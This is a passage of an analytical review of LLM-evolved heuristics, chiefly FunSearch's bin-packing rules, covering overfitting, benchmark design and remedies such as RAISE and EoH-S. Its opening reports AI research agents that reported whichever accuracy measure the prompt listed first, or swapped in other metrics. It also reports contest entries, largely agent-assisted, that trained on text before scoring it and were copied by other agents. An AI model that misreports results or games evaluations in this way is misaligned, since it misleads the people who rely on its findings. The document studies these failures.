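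In the last experiment, the systems could report two equally valid accuracy measures, one weighted toward sequences with many different shapes and the other toward sequences with many colors. The team corrupted the test labels to make one measure worse. Neither system consistently reported the more favorable one. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, including the ten where it was worse. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in about 40% of its runs and used others, such as its training loss.

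Readers of the finished papers would miss most of these problems. For each kind of fault, Luo and colleagues had a language model audit 200 projects, half of them faulty. Some of the faults were planted by hand. The model was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% when it also saw the logs and code.

With the full record, the audit detected selection on test results in 67% of faulty projects, up from 32%, but it also flagged 27% of sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, only about one flag in five would be correct. Such an audit could help leaderboard maintainers decide which entries to examine, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to change an entry's rank.

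### Invalid entries that spread through a contest

A public leaderboard can steer a search by many separate agents. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a 2026 contest to build the best small language model. The model's weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The score was the model's loss on a fixed set of held-out web text, which measures how badly it predicts that text. Participants had the data and the evaluation scripts, so they could score as many candidates as their computing resources allowed. Over eight weeks, more than 1,000 people made more than 2,000 submissions, most of them with the help of coding agents.

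Some entries continued to train the model during the evaluation. OpenAI accepted one that trained only on chunks of text it had already scored and reset the model at the start of each document. Scoring must come first, because a model that has trained on a chunk has already seen the answer it is supposed to predict. The two orders may differ by only a few lines of code.

OpenAI reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. This confirms that the programs achieved their scores within the rules, but a program tuned to quirks of the fixed text would pass the same check. Measuring the effect of such tuning would require testing the programs on fresh text from the same source.

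Many submissions made small changes to the leading entries. This spread good ideas quickly, but when an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and developed the invalid idea further. The leaderboard worked much like FunSearch's database of programs, except that others could copy entries before anyone had checked them. On some days, hundreds of submissions arrived, more than the organisers could inspect by hand, so OpenAI built a bot on its coding agent Codex to flag suspicious entries for human review.

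## Why evolved bin-packing rules fit the instances they were scored on

Tuning to fixed instances is easier to study in bin packing than in Parameter Golf because a short program can generate any number of new item lists, and the evolved rules are small enough to analyze part by part.

### FunSearch's data and results

Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved rules for two kinds of lists. The first, described earlier, has item sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. The second has bins that hold 100 and item sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads. With the team's settings (shape 3, scale 45), the average size is about 40, and only about 8% of items are smaller than 20.

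| | Even sizes, 20 to 100 | Weibull sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Search set | 20 lists of 120 items | 5 lists of 5,000 items |
| Selection set | 20 lists of 250 items | 5 lists of 5,000 items |
| Test set | OR1 to OR4, with 20 lists each | 5 lists of 5,000 items, 5 of 10,000 and 1 of 100,000 |

Some accounts of FunSearch mention 20 search lists and others mention 5. Both numbers are correct, but they belong to different distributions.

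The test results below come from Romera-Paredes and colleagues, except for the last column, which follows from the two before it.

| Test lists | Items per list | Excess bins, BestFit | Excess bins, evolved rule | Bins saved relative to BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% | 0.5% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% | 1.8% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% | 2.1% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% | 2.4% |
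| Weibull | 5,000 | 3.98% | 0.68% | 3.2% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 3.90% | 0.32% | 3.4% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 3.79% | 0.03% | 3.6% |

An OR4 list needs at least about 400 bins. BestFit uses about 20 more, and the evolved rule uses about 10 more. The longest Weibull list needs about 40,000 bins. BestFit uses about 1,500 more, and the evolved rule uses about 12 more.

Little of the Weibull result comes from reporting a lucky search. The team ran that search ten times, and every run found a rule that beat BestFit. On the lists of 10,000 items, the ten rules averaged 0.44% (± 0.11) excess bins. The published rule, at 0.32%, is only slightly better than that average, while BestFit is more than three percentage points worse.

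The team also prevented one form of overfitting by manually excluding functions that explicitly used the number of bins. It wanted rules that would work on lists of any length.

### The rule for sizes from 20 to 100

The best rule for the even sizes bases a bin's priority only on how much space the bin would have left after receiving the item. If several bins tie for the highest priority, the item goes into the first of them in the list.

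| Space left after adding the item | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | between 0.9 and 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available, and its priority is always 0.99 because even the largest item would leave 50 units free. Bins that would have 8 to 21 units left have lower priorities, so the rule never chooses them. The code divides this range into six cases, but Herrmann and Pallez point out that the distinctions have no effect. Any priorities below 0.99 would produce the same packings.

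In practice, the rule puts each item in a bin that the item would almost fill, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the first open bin that would still have at least 22 units free. If no open bin meets either condition, it starts a new one.

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the only open bin has 75 units free. BestFit puts the item there, leaving 15 units free. No item is smaller than 20, so those 15 units will stay empty. The evolved rule gives the open bin a priority of 0.97 and an empty bin 0.99, so it opens a new bin and leaves the 75 units free for items that fill them more closely.

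The next item has one of 81 equally likely sizes:

- With a size from 68 to 75 (a 10% chance), it nearly fills the old bin.
- With a size from 20 to 53 (42%), it fits and leaves at least 22 units for another item.
- With a size from 54 to 67 (17%), it would fit, but the rule keeps it out of the old bin.
- With a size above 75 (31%), it doesn't fit.

The rule may have to wait some time for a good match, but waiting costs little if many items are still to come.

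Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave much the same explanation. They noted that BestFit can leave gaps of 18 or 19 units, just too small for the smallest item, and that the evolved rules tend to avoid such gaps. Herrmann and Pallez add the exact range of gaps the rule avoids.

There is no longer a reason to avoid these gaps if some items are small enough to fit in them. If sizes ran from 1 to 100, about one item in seven would fit into a gap of 15 units, so BestFit's choice would often waste nothing. The rule would still open a new bin, because it evolved on lists where the smallest size was 20 and doesn't adjust to the sizes that arrive.

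As an extreme case, suppose 600 items of size 10 arrive. BestFit puts 15 in each bin and uses 40 bins, which is optimal. The evolved rule uses 50 bins because it stops at 12 items per bin, where a thirteenth would leave 20 units free.

### Why the rule needs long lists

Keeping bins open for later items helps only if enough items are still to come. If the item of size 60 were the last on the list, opening a new bin for it would waste one. Every list ends with some bins that the rule was keeping open for later items. This waste is a much larger share of the total when a list needs 30 bins than when it needs 400. Herrmann and Pallez measured this on 1,000 new lists with the same even sizes and found that BestFit does better on average when fewer than about 90 items arrive.

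Asta, Özcan and Parkes (2016), in *CHAMP*, evolved packing rules for bins of capacity 9 and items of size 1 to 9. BestFit beat these rules on lists of 50 items but lost to them on lists of a million. *CHAMP* calls this the horizon effect.

The search lists for the even sizes had 120 items, not far above the length at which BestFit stops doing better. This helps explain why the evolved rule saves only 0.5% of bins on OR1 and more on every longer collection. Longer lists gave the rule more time to benefit from the space it had saved, so a change in the instances doesn't always hurt a rule.

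The rule still accepts gaps of up to 7 units, although no item can fill those either. If it accepted only exact fits, only an item of exactly 75 could close the bin with 75 units free in one step, a 1-in-81 chance instead of 8 in 81. Asta and colleagues found that such compromises mattered with bins of capacity 20 and items from 5 to 10. Performance became much worse when they banned every placement that left an unusable gap.

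### The Weibull rule

The best Weibull rule is four lines of code, but its behavior is much harder to work out. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it first computes

f = (b − 100)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

It then makes f negative unless the item fits the bin exactly. If the rule stopped there, it would be easy to understand, because it would use an exact fit if one existed and otherwise nearly always open a new bin. But the last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list.

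This makes the decision depend on the order of the bins. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives, and two open bins have 45 and 70 units free. The values of f are 76.9 for the first, 25.6 for the second and 6.4 for an empty bin. The final scores are:

| Order of the open bins | Bin with 45 free | Bin with 70 free | First empty bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, then 70 | −76.9 | 51.3 | 19.2 | Bin with 70 free |
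| 70, then 45 | −51.3 | −25.6 | 70.5 | New bin |

Both rows have the same item and the same free space. The order reflects only which bin opened first, and that has no obvious bearing on where the item should go.

Herrmann and Pallez couldn't explain the rule from its code, so they studied its behavior. They ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of WorstFit, which puts an item in the emptiest open bin with room. When both rules used an open bin, they usually chose the same one. But the evolved rule often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have left less than about 20 units free in an open one.

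From this, Herrmann and Pallez derived an approximate description of the rule. It uses an exact fit if there is one. Otherwise it uses the emptiest open bin if more than about 20 units would remain, and opens a new bin if not. This is close to the rule for even sizes, and the reason is similar, because few Weibull items are small enough to fill a gap of under 20 units. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code, and Herrmann and Pallez say that the rule departs from their description by a non-negligible amount.

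They conclude that the rule is readable but not interpretable, since nobody could have predicted from the code that it would beat BestFit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had presented readable programs as an advantage of FunSearch. The rule for even sizes mostly supports that claim, but the Weibull rule doesn't. The difference also matters for detecting overfitting, because a reader can see that the even-sizes rule depends on a minimum item size and predict when it will fail, but has to run tests to find out when the Weibull rule will.

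### A rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez turned the common behavior of the two evolved rules into a simple family of rules with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units free in some open bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider the open bins that would keep at least b units free, and choose among them with a standard rule such as FirstFit, which takes the first one, or WorstFit.
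3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

The evolved rule for even sizes is the FirstFit version with a = 7 and b = 22, except that it sometimes treats two tight fits as equal. Herrmann and Pallez compared it with a smoothed version on 1,000 lists of 500 items. The two used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the lists and never differed by more than one.

They then tried many pairs of thresholds for each distribution.

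| | Even sizes, 20 to 100 | Weibull sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule in step 2 | FirstFit | WorstFit |
| Best thresholds | a = 5, b = 24 | a = 1, b = 21 |
| Bins saved relative to FunSearch's rule | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| Bins saved relative to BestFit | 2.71% | 3.39% |

On a list of 500 items with even sizes, 0.71% is about one and a half bins. The Weibull margin is much smaller, and Herrmann and Pallez say the two rules perform similarly there. Their rule also beats a Weibull rule from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics, by 0.15%.

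If the same lists were used to choose the thresholds and to compare the rules, the margins are slightly too favorable to the simple rule. The effect should be small for the even sizes, because a search over two whole numbers has little room to overfit (2,500 combinations amount to about 11 bits) and several neighboring pairs performed about as well as the best one.

All of the experiments, including the tuning, ran in a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from a language model. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Herrmann and Pallez already knew that rules better than BestFit existed and had studied two of them. They acknowledge that this probably helped.

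With fixed thresholds, the simple rule is as specialized as the evolved ones. It also puts only 12 items of size 10 in each bin, and so uses 25% more bins than necessary. Herrmann and Pallez derive a smaller loss for unfavorable lists, a factor of c/(c − b) for bins of capacity c, or 19% here, because they assume that bins fill to exactly c − b. The rule can stop filling a bin earlier if the next item would leave slightly less than b units. When they call their approach more general, they mean that anyone can easily choose new thresholds for a new distribution.

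### Discovery or tuning

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch found new algorithms that beat traditional ones on "well-studied distributions of interest". Herrmann and Pallez reply that the distributions were easy and that nobody had studied them. They found no earlier work on online packing with Weibull sizes, or with sizes drawn uniformly from a range that starts above zero. They think this is most likely because researchers hadn't considered these cases important.

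The claim that nobody had studied the even sizes is wrong. In 2011, Özcan and Parkes, in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, had already evolved rules for sizes that start above zero. Each rule is a table that gives a score for every combination of item size and free space. A genetic algorithm, with no language model, fills in the scores by mixing and randomly changing earlier tables. For bins of capacity 20 and items of size 5 to 10, they evolved tables on 50 lists of 500 items and tested them on 100 new lists of 100,000. The best table filled bins to 98.4% on average, compared with 91.5% for BestFit.

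Asta and colleagues later applied the method to ten distributions, one of which has bins of 150 and items spread evenly from 20 to 100, as in FunSearch. Their table filled bins to 97.88% on average, compared with 95.82% for BestFit, so it used about 2.1% fewer bins. FunSearch's rule uses 2.4% fewer bins than BestFit on OR4, but those lists have 1,000 items and the table was tested on 100,000, so the figures don't show which rule is better.

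This earlier work weakens FunSearch's claim more than it weakens the criticism. A genetic algorithm had beaten BestFit on the same distribution seven years before, so the improvement wasn't new, but FunSearch expressed it much more compactly, with a dozen conditions instead of a large table. Asta and colleagues had thought a neat arithmetic formula was unlikely to capture the irregular patterns in their best tables, but they didn't rule out good rules with a simpler structure, and Herrmann and Pallez later found one.

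The choice of baseline also makes the evolved rules look more impressive. BestFit has no settings and uses no information about the distribution of item sizes, while the search could learn from the lists that small items never arrive. Much of the measured gain may therefore come from knowing the distribution. A fairer baseline is a simple rule with a few settings, tuned to the same distribution. FunSearch's rule for evenly distributed sizes loses to that baseline by 0.71%, and its Weibull rule roughly ties with it.

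The claim that the problem was easy is well supported, at least in hindsight. A genetic algorithm and a rule with two thresholds both beat BestFit by about as much as FunSearch did. Romera-Paredes and colleagues showed that a language model proposes better changes than random edits, but they tested this on a problem related to cap sets, not on bin packing.

Still, Herrmann and Pallez read the claim of discovery rather broadly. The original paper's abstract bases its statement about the first discoveries on established open problems on the cap set result. For bin packing, it claims only new rules that improve on widely used ones, and the evidence supports this if "improve" means using fewer bins on these two distributions. The paper's title, however, uses the phrase "mathematical discoveries" without distinguishing between the two results.

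### Fitting the lists or fitting the distribution

A packing rule can fit its search set in two ways. It can fit the particular lists, for example by treating items of size 73 differently because that happened to help on three of the 20 lists. This advantage would disappear on new lists from the same generator. Or it can fit the distribution behind the lists, for example by avoiding gaps too small for an item of size 20. This advantage remains on new lists from the same generator but may disappear when item sizes, bin capacity or list length change. In the earlier notation, a rule that fits the lists has a large S − F, and a rule that fits the distribution may have a large F − D.

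FunSearch's rules mainly fit the distribution the lists were drawn from, rather than the individual lists. On the 20 lists of OR3, which the search never used, the rule for even sizes used about 2.1% fewer bins than BestFit. On Herrmann and Pallez's 1,000 new lists of the same length, it used 2.0% fewer. The rule's structure also suggests this, since the gaps it avoids end at 21 units, just above the minimum item size set by the generator.

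The rule may also be slightly overfitted to the particular lists used in the search. The search produced thresholds of 7 and 22, but 5 and 24 work better on lists of 500 items. The 20 search lists may have favored 7 and 22 by chance, the best thresholds may be different for lists of 120 items, or the search may not have tried 5 and 24. Repeatedly tuning the two thresholds on fresh sets of 20 short lists would show how much they vary by chance.

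Overfitting to particular lists is easy to avoid when a program generates them. Asta and colleagues gave all the tables in a generation the same list of 100,000 items, so no table could win by getting easier items. They switched lists every ten generations, which made it harder for a table to survive by fitting just one. When they switched every generation, the search performed much worse. FunSearch kept a fixed collection of lists, and Evolution of Heuristics later evolved its own rule on the same five Weibull lists.

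Adding lists from the same generator doesn't reduce a rule's fit to that generator's distribution. A search on a million lists with item sizes from 20 to 100 would still favor a rule that avoids leaving gaps of 15 units, which no item can fill, and would do so more reliably than a search on fewer lists.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. Asta and colleagues treat fitting the distribution as the goal. They argue that users often have items with particular characteristics and would benefit from a rule that exploits them, especially if a computer can easily retune it when the items change. Burke, Hyde and colleagues (2007), in *Automatic heuristic generation with genetic programming*, had already described the choice as between a "jack-of-all-trades" and a "master of one". According to Özcan and Parkes, that study showed that there is a trade-off between performance and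 generality and that the choice of training instances is crucial.

A warehouse could use FunSearch's rule with some confidence if its smallest item has size 20 and it packs hundreds of items at a time. There is much less reason to trust the rule when the sizes and number of items are unknown. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) found in *Beyond the Hype* that many such evolved rules work well only on a narrow range of instances.

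## How the evolved rules perform when the instances change

FunSearch's packing rules save bins by exploiting the item sizes they evolved on. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart tested how much of that advantage remains on other instances by running ten packing rules on 6,064 lists from 12 public datasets. The lists have between 27 and a million items, and the bin capacities range from 50 to 1.5 million. Some datasets came from work on offline packing, where the whole list is known in advance, so the team shuffled the items to make them suitable for online packing.

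### Ten rules on twelve datasets

Language models wrote five of the rules. Three come from FunSearch: the rule for even sizes, a second rule that evolved on the same kind of lists, and the Weibull rule. The other two evolved on Weibull sizes and come from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), in which a language model describes an idea in words and also writes the code. One of them came from a version of the search without the descriptions. The five hand-made rules are BestFit, FirstFit, WorstFit, a variant of WorstFit that tries the second-emptiest bin first, and NextFit, which keeps only one bin open at a time.

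BestFit ranked first, with 5.85% excess bins on average, and FunSearch's rule for even sizes came second. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last with 113.21%, so it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. It was the worst of the ten on every dataset, including one of Weibull sizes generated with different settings.

The evolved rules do beat BestFit on lists like those they evolved on. The even-sizes rule's excess is half of BestFit's on OR4 (2.47% against 4.94%), and the Weibull rule's excess is a sixth of BestFit's on Weibull lists of 5,000 items (0.69% against 4.14%).

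Some of the excess on the 12 datasets is unavoidable, because the lower bound is calculated as if items could be split between bins. If bins hold 100 and every item has size 60, each item needs its own bin, so every rule has 67% excess. Differences between rules are therefore more informative than the percentages. The overall average may also depend heavily on one dataset of random lists, which makes up 63% of the total. But BestFit had or tied for the lowest excess on ten of the 12 datasets, so its first place doesn't depend on that dataset.

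The even-sizes rule probably did well because it behaves almost like FirstFit when bins are large. It avoids leaving 8 to 21 units free, which matters in a bin of 150 but is at most about 0.2% of a bin of 10,000. Apart from occasional tight fits, in large bins it places each item in the first open bin with room, as FirstFit does.

The Weibull rule has no such fallback. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Weibull lists with larger bins. With 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, the rule used 61.7% excess bins, compared with 1.24% for BestFit. Its excess was 22.6% with 5,000 items and 12.1% with 10,000.

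If the items average about 40, as in FunSearch's own settings, these lists need about 80, 400 and 800 bins, and the rule uses roughly 50, 90 and 100 more than that. The excess grows much more slowly than the list, which suggests that the rule builds up a stock of partly filled bins and needs a very long list to fill them. This is the horizon effect again, but with a larger stock. A bin of 500 holds about 12 such items, while a bin of 100 holds two or three.

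### Retuning the constants

Evolved rules contain numbers chosen during the search, such as the limits of 7 and 22 units in the even-sizes rule. Sim and colleagues tried to improve these numbers with irace, a standard tuning program. For each rule, they generated five new lists from the distribution the rule had evolved on and usually gave irace 5,000 evaluations. The table shows the excess bins for the two FunSearch rules that evolved on even sizes.

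| Test lists | BestFit | Even-sizes rule | Even-sizes rule, retuned | Second rule | Second rule, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 5.81% | 5.30% | 5.71% | 5.20% | 5.40% |
| OR2 (250 items) | 6.06% | 4.19% | 6.06% | 5.12% | 5.17% |
| OR3 (500 items) | 5.37% | 3.11% | 5.54% | 4.22% | 4.37% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 4.94% | 2.47% | 5.16% | 3.84% | 3.97% |

Retuning made the even-sizes rule worse on all four collections, although the tuning lists came from its own distribution. On OR4 its excess more than doubled, and it fell behind BestFit.

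Five lists were probably too few for tuning. If each had 120 items, the evolved rule saved only about one bin over BestFit across all five, so a setting that saved two by chance would have looked better than the original. irace could have selected its settings on this kind of noise. But Sim and colleagues give no scores for the tuning lists, so irace may instead have failed to find settings that did well even there.

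Retuning hardly changed the Weibull rules' performance on their own distribution. On lists of 5,000 items, for example, the average excess of FunSearch's rule went from 0.69% to 0.71%. Retuning also made little difference across the 12 datasets, where the largest change in any rule's average excess was a relative increase of 2.5%. Sim and colleagues suggest that the rules are too specialized for tuning to help.

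The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because irace tuned each rule only on lists from its original distribution. A fair test would retune the rule on lists from the new distribution. Herrmann and Pallez did this with their two-threshold rule, which needed only different thresholds to do well on both even and Weibull sizes.

### Lists that only one rule wins

Sim and colleagues also searched for lists on which one rule beats the other nine. An evolutionary search started with random items of sizes 20 to 100 and rearranged them until the target rule used fewer bins than any other. It found 100 such lists for every rule except NextFit, or 900 in total.

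A win on one of these lists is weak evidence of a rule's usual performance. In the earlier five-item example, swapping two neighboring items made BestFit win instead of lose. A more informative measure is how close each rule came to the winner on the 800 lists evolved for other rules. The last column gives the same measure for the public datasets, again counting only lists the rule didn't win.

| Rule | Within 2% of the winner, evolved lists | Within 1%, evolved lists | Within 1%, public datasets |
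|---|---|---|---|
| BestFit | 53% | 12% | 40% |
| FunSearch, even sizes | 77% | 20% | 30% |
| FunSearch, second rule | 78% | 28% | 27% |
| FunSearch, Weibull | 0% | 0% | 0.07% |

The first two FunSearch rules outperformed BestFit on the evolved lists but not on the public datasets. The items in the evolved lists were in unusual orders, but their sizes stayed between 20 and 100, the range on which both rules had evolved. The rules therefore kept their advantage when the order of the items changed but lost it when the sizes changed.

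### Adding hard lists during the search

If a rule fails on item sizes it has never met, one remedy is to add such sizes to the evaluator. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, do this automatically. Their system evolves packing rules with a language model, much as EoH does, and regularly searches for lists on which the current best rule performs badly. This is called adversarial instance search. A bin-packing run works as follows:

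1. The evaluator starts with five Weibull lists, each with 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. The language model proposes rules, and the ten with the lowest average excess survive.
2. After every five generations of rules, RAISE creates eight new distributions of item sizes. Each one adds or subtracts some of nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or two separate clusters, from the average training distribution.
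3. If a new distribution is too far from the nearest training list, RAISE moves it closer.
4. RAISE draws a list from each distribution and packs it with the current best rule. It keeps the four distributions on which the rule did worst, then combines and changes them to create new ones. This search runs for four generations.
5. The worst list joins the evaluator's collection, and RAISE rescores all the surviving rules.

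The distance d in step 3 is the average absolute difference between two descriptions of item sizes. If a new distribution p lies farther than a fixed limit ε from the nearest training description b, RAISE replaces it with

b + (ε/d)(p − b).

With ε = 0.002 and d = 0.008, for example, it keeps a quarter of the change. If the description contains one probability for each of the 200 possible sizes, a distance of 0.002 means that 20% of the items have moved to other sizes. At a distance of 0.01, all of them have moved, so a limit of 0.01 would allow any change.

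The goal is a rule with the best possible worst case within this distance, but the evaluator averages over all the lists it has collected, because scoring each rule on its worst list alone made the search unstable. The method finds bad lists without using the language model. Liu and colleagues estimate that a run of 1,000 proposed rules costs $1.79 in model fees, about the same as a run of EoH.

The team tested the rules on five other distributions, three list lengths and four bin capacities, which gives 60 datasets of five lists each. The table shows the percentage of excess bins for lists of 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. ReEvo is a variant of EoH in which the language model also writes notes on why some rules did better than others.

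| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestFit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.78 |
| ReEvo | 5.47 | 6.54 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.79 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 3.81 | 4.23 | 0.82 | 3.44 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.79 | 3.40 | 1.01 | 0.27 | 2.64 | 2.02 |
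| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.67 | 2.76 | 2.06 | 0.35 | 2.80 | 1.93 |

EoH and ReEvo did worse than BestFit on four of the five distributions. The exception was the lognormal distribution, which probably resembles the training data most closely, since it also has a single peak and mostly small items.

With ε = 0.002, RAISE averaged 1.95% over all 60 datasets, lower than BestFit's 2.10%. It did slightly worse than BestFit on uniform, normal and exponential sizes, so its lead came entirely from the other two distributions. On lists of 1,000 items, BestFit was better at three of the four capacities.

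RAISE clearly avoids the large losses of EoH and ReEvo. The paper's headline figure of up to 19 times compares EoH (5.30%) with RAISE (0.27%) on exponential sizes, using ε = 0.005 instead of the main setting. The summary wrongly presents it as how much worse existing methods get when the distribution changes. Liu and colleagues do not give bin-packing results for the Weibull training distribution, so it is unclear how much performance RAISE gives up there.

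The rule that RAISE produced looks less tied to particular sizes than FunSearch's even-sizes rule. It mainly measures the remaining space in a bin relative to the sizes of the bin and the arriving item. For example, it estimates how many items 60% as large as the current one would fit in that space.

### How RAISE's distance limit was chosen

RAISE's average excess ranged from 1.67% to 2.86% across the four values of ε, so whether it beats BestFit depends on ε. Liu and colleagues compared the four values on the test distributions, then used the best one, 0.002, for the rest of their bin-packing results. They describe no separate data for choosing it.

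If the test scores determined that choice, the test distributions became a selection set, which is the same fault as steering a Kaggle agent with test scores, although with only four options. The average over the four limits is 2.12%, which is worse than BestFit's 1.95%. By the table's figures, three of the four limits roughly match or beat BestFit, counting 2.02% as a near match, and the fourth does much worse.

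Luck may also explain part of the spread. As the limit rises, the average falls from 2.86% to 1.67%, rises to 2.02% and then falls to 1.93%. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs with the same limit, so the best setting may have come out ahead by chance.

The team's ablation tests, which remove one part of the system at a time, suggest that hard lists help, but they too give little reason to think that a particular distance matters. Over all 60 datasets, removing the search for hard lists raised the average excess from 1.95% to 3.60%, while removing the distance limit raised it only to 2.01%. But skipping step 3, which should have a similar effect to removing the limit, raised it to 5.96%. Liu and colleagues explain this last result by saying that the search then found extreme lists, but removing the limit should have allowed those too.

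The test distributions also share uniform, normal and triangular shapes with the distributions that RAISE uses to build hard lists. The limit keeps the search from reproducing the test distributions exactly, but a test on unrelated shapes would be more convincing.

Two other tasks are a cleaner check because the team used ε = 0.002 for both without comparing limits on them. In job scheduling with 20 machines, RAISE's schedules took 0.9% less time than ReEvo's and 1.2% less than EoH's. In vehicle routing, RAISE was slightly better than both with five or ten vehicles and slightly worse than EoH with 15. These gains are small, but EoH and ReEvo hadn't failed on these tasks as they had in bin packing.

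A better procedure would be to choose ε on distributions that are neither building blocks nor test cases, repeat the search several times for each limit, and run the final test once.

### Sets of complementary rules

A search can also keep several rules that do poorly on different lists. Suppose rule A has 3% excess bins on each of two lists, rule B has 1% and 6%, and rule C has 6% and 1%. A search for one rule would keep A, because it averages 3% while B and C each average 3.5%. But if someone could pick the better of B and C for each list, the average would be 1%.

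EoH-S evolves sets of ten rules on this principle. It scores a set H on m lists as

F(H) = (1/m) Σᵢ min f(h, i),

where f(h, i) is the excess of rule h on list i and the minimum is over the rules in H. To choose survivors, it first takes the rule with the lowest average, then repeatedly adds the rule that lowers F the most.

Liu and colleagues evolved the sets on 128 Weibull lists with bins of capacity 100, then tested them with larger bins. With 10,000 items and a capacity of 200, EoH-S used 0.14% excess bins, compared with 1.54% for BestFit. The gains over other evolved rules were much smaller on most public benchmarks. On one of the datasets that Sim and colleagues also used, EoH-S had 15.2% excess and the ten best EoH rules together had 15.3%. The difference was larger on another, a small set of hard lists, where EoH-S had 9.5% excess and the ten EoH rules had 13.8%.

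*EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by using each rule's results on individual lists throughout the search, for example to pair parents with different strengths. It also trains the language model on the rules the model has written. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, four rules together averaged 0.64% excess bins on six groups of Weibull lists, compared with 1.15% for the single rule with the best training score and 2.40% for BestFit.

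Most of the advantage over competing systems came from using a set of rules rather than a single one. CALM, which also trains its language model during the search, averaged 1.17% with a single rule, almost the same as EPOCH's 1.15%. With four rules, CALM improved only to 1.15%.

EoH-S and EPOCH both score a set of rules by running every rule on each test list and counting only the best result. If the whole list is known in advance, a user can do the same and keep the best packing. In online packing, however, the items are already in their bins by the time anyone knows which rule was best. The set's score is then the most that a perfect choice of rule could achieve, like the scores of the oracle that picked Kaggle submissions.

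Taking the minimum also lets luck improve the score, because even if four rules perform equally well on average, one will often use one bin fewer than the others on a particular list. A fair online test would choose the rule before the first item arrives. EPOCH's tests also change only the list length and bin capacity, so they don't show how the set of rules would do on item sizes that don't follow a Weibull distribution.

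### A rule for each class of lists

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, study how to choose a rule in advance. They divided bin-packing lists into 4,500 classes by five features: number of items, size distribution, arrival order, bin capacity, and average item size relative to the bin. They ran a separate EoH search for each of 3,150 classes and kept the remaining 1,350 to test unfamiliar combinations of features.

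On new lists from the familiar classes, the specialist rules used 4.67% excess bins. A single EoH rule for all classes used 10.93%, almost the same as BestFit's 10.94%. For lists from the unfamiliar classes, a small neural network chose among the rules of the five most similar familiar classes, which gave 4.62% excess bins, compared with 10.85% for BestFit. Choosing at random among rules from similar classes gave 4.95%, so a rough match was enough to get most of the improvement.

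The specialist searches were less reliable than these averages suggest. After evolving a rule for each class, Zhang and colleagues also tried the rules from the 20 most similar classes and kept whichever worked best. Without this step, the excess on familiar classes was 7.01%. Many classes must therefore have done better with a similar class's rule than with their own.

The order of arrival may explain much of the gain over BestFit. In two of the three orders, items arrive sorted by size, which a rule can exploit. Suppose bins hold 100, and three items of size 30 arrive, followed by three of size 70. BestFit puts the small items together and then needs a new bin for each large one, using four bins in total. A rule designed for increasing sizes can put each small item in its own bin, leaving exactly enough room for the large ones, and use only three. On a shuffled list, leaving that room would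 be less likely to help.

The approach also assumes that the user knows the five features before packing begins. A warehouse manager may know the bin capacity but has to forecast the number and average size of tomorrow's items. The tests used the correct features, so they don't show how much a bad forecast would worsen the packing.

### Counterexamples for a network-routing rule

In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) use mathematical analysis to find inputs on which a rule falls far short of the optimum, whereas the other remedies find difficult cases by trial and error. They tested their system, Robusta, on routing traffic through a computer network, not on bin packing. The search started from a rule used at Microsoft that sends small traffic demands along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest.

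The analysis tool MetaOpt found inputs on which the starting rule did badly. A second tool, XPlain, grouped such inputs into regions and described how the rule's decisions differed from the optimal ones. A language model turned this information into suggestions, and a FunSearch-style search used them to write a specialist rule for each region. In one region, a few large demands shared busy links with many small ones. The starting rule routed the small demands first and left too little room for the large ones, so the specialist rule served the large demands first.

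Karimi and colleagues compared FunSearch and Robusta on 1,500 held-out inputs for a network with 20 nodes. They measured each method's worst shortfall from the optimum as a percentage of the starting rule's worst shortfall. The figure was 14% for FunSearch and 0.5% for Robusta. Robusta was also better on average, with 0.01% against 2.07%.

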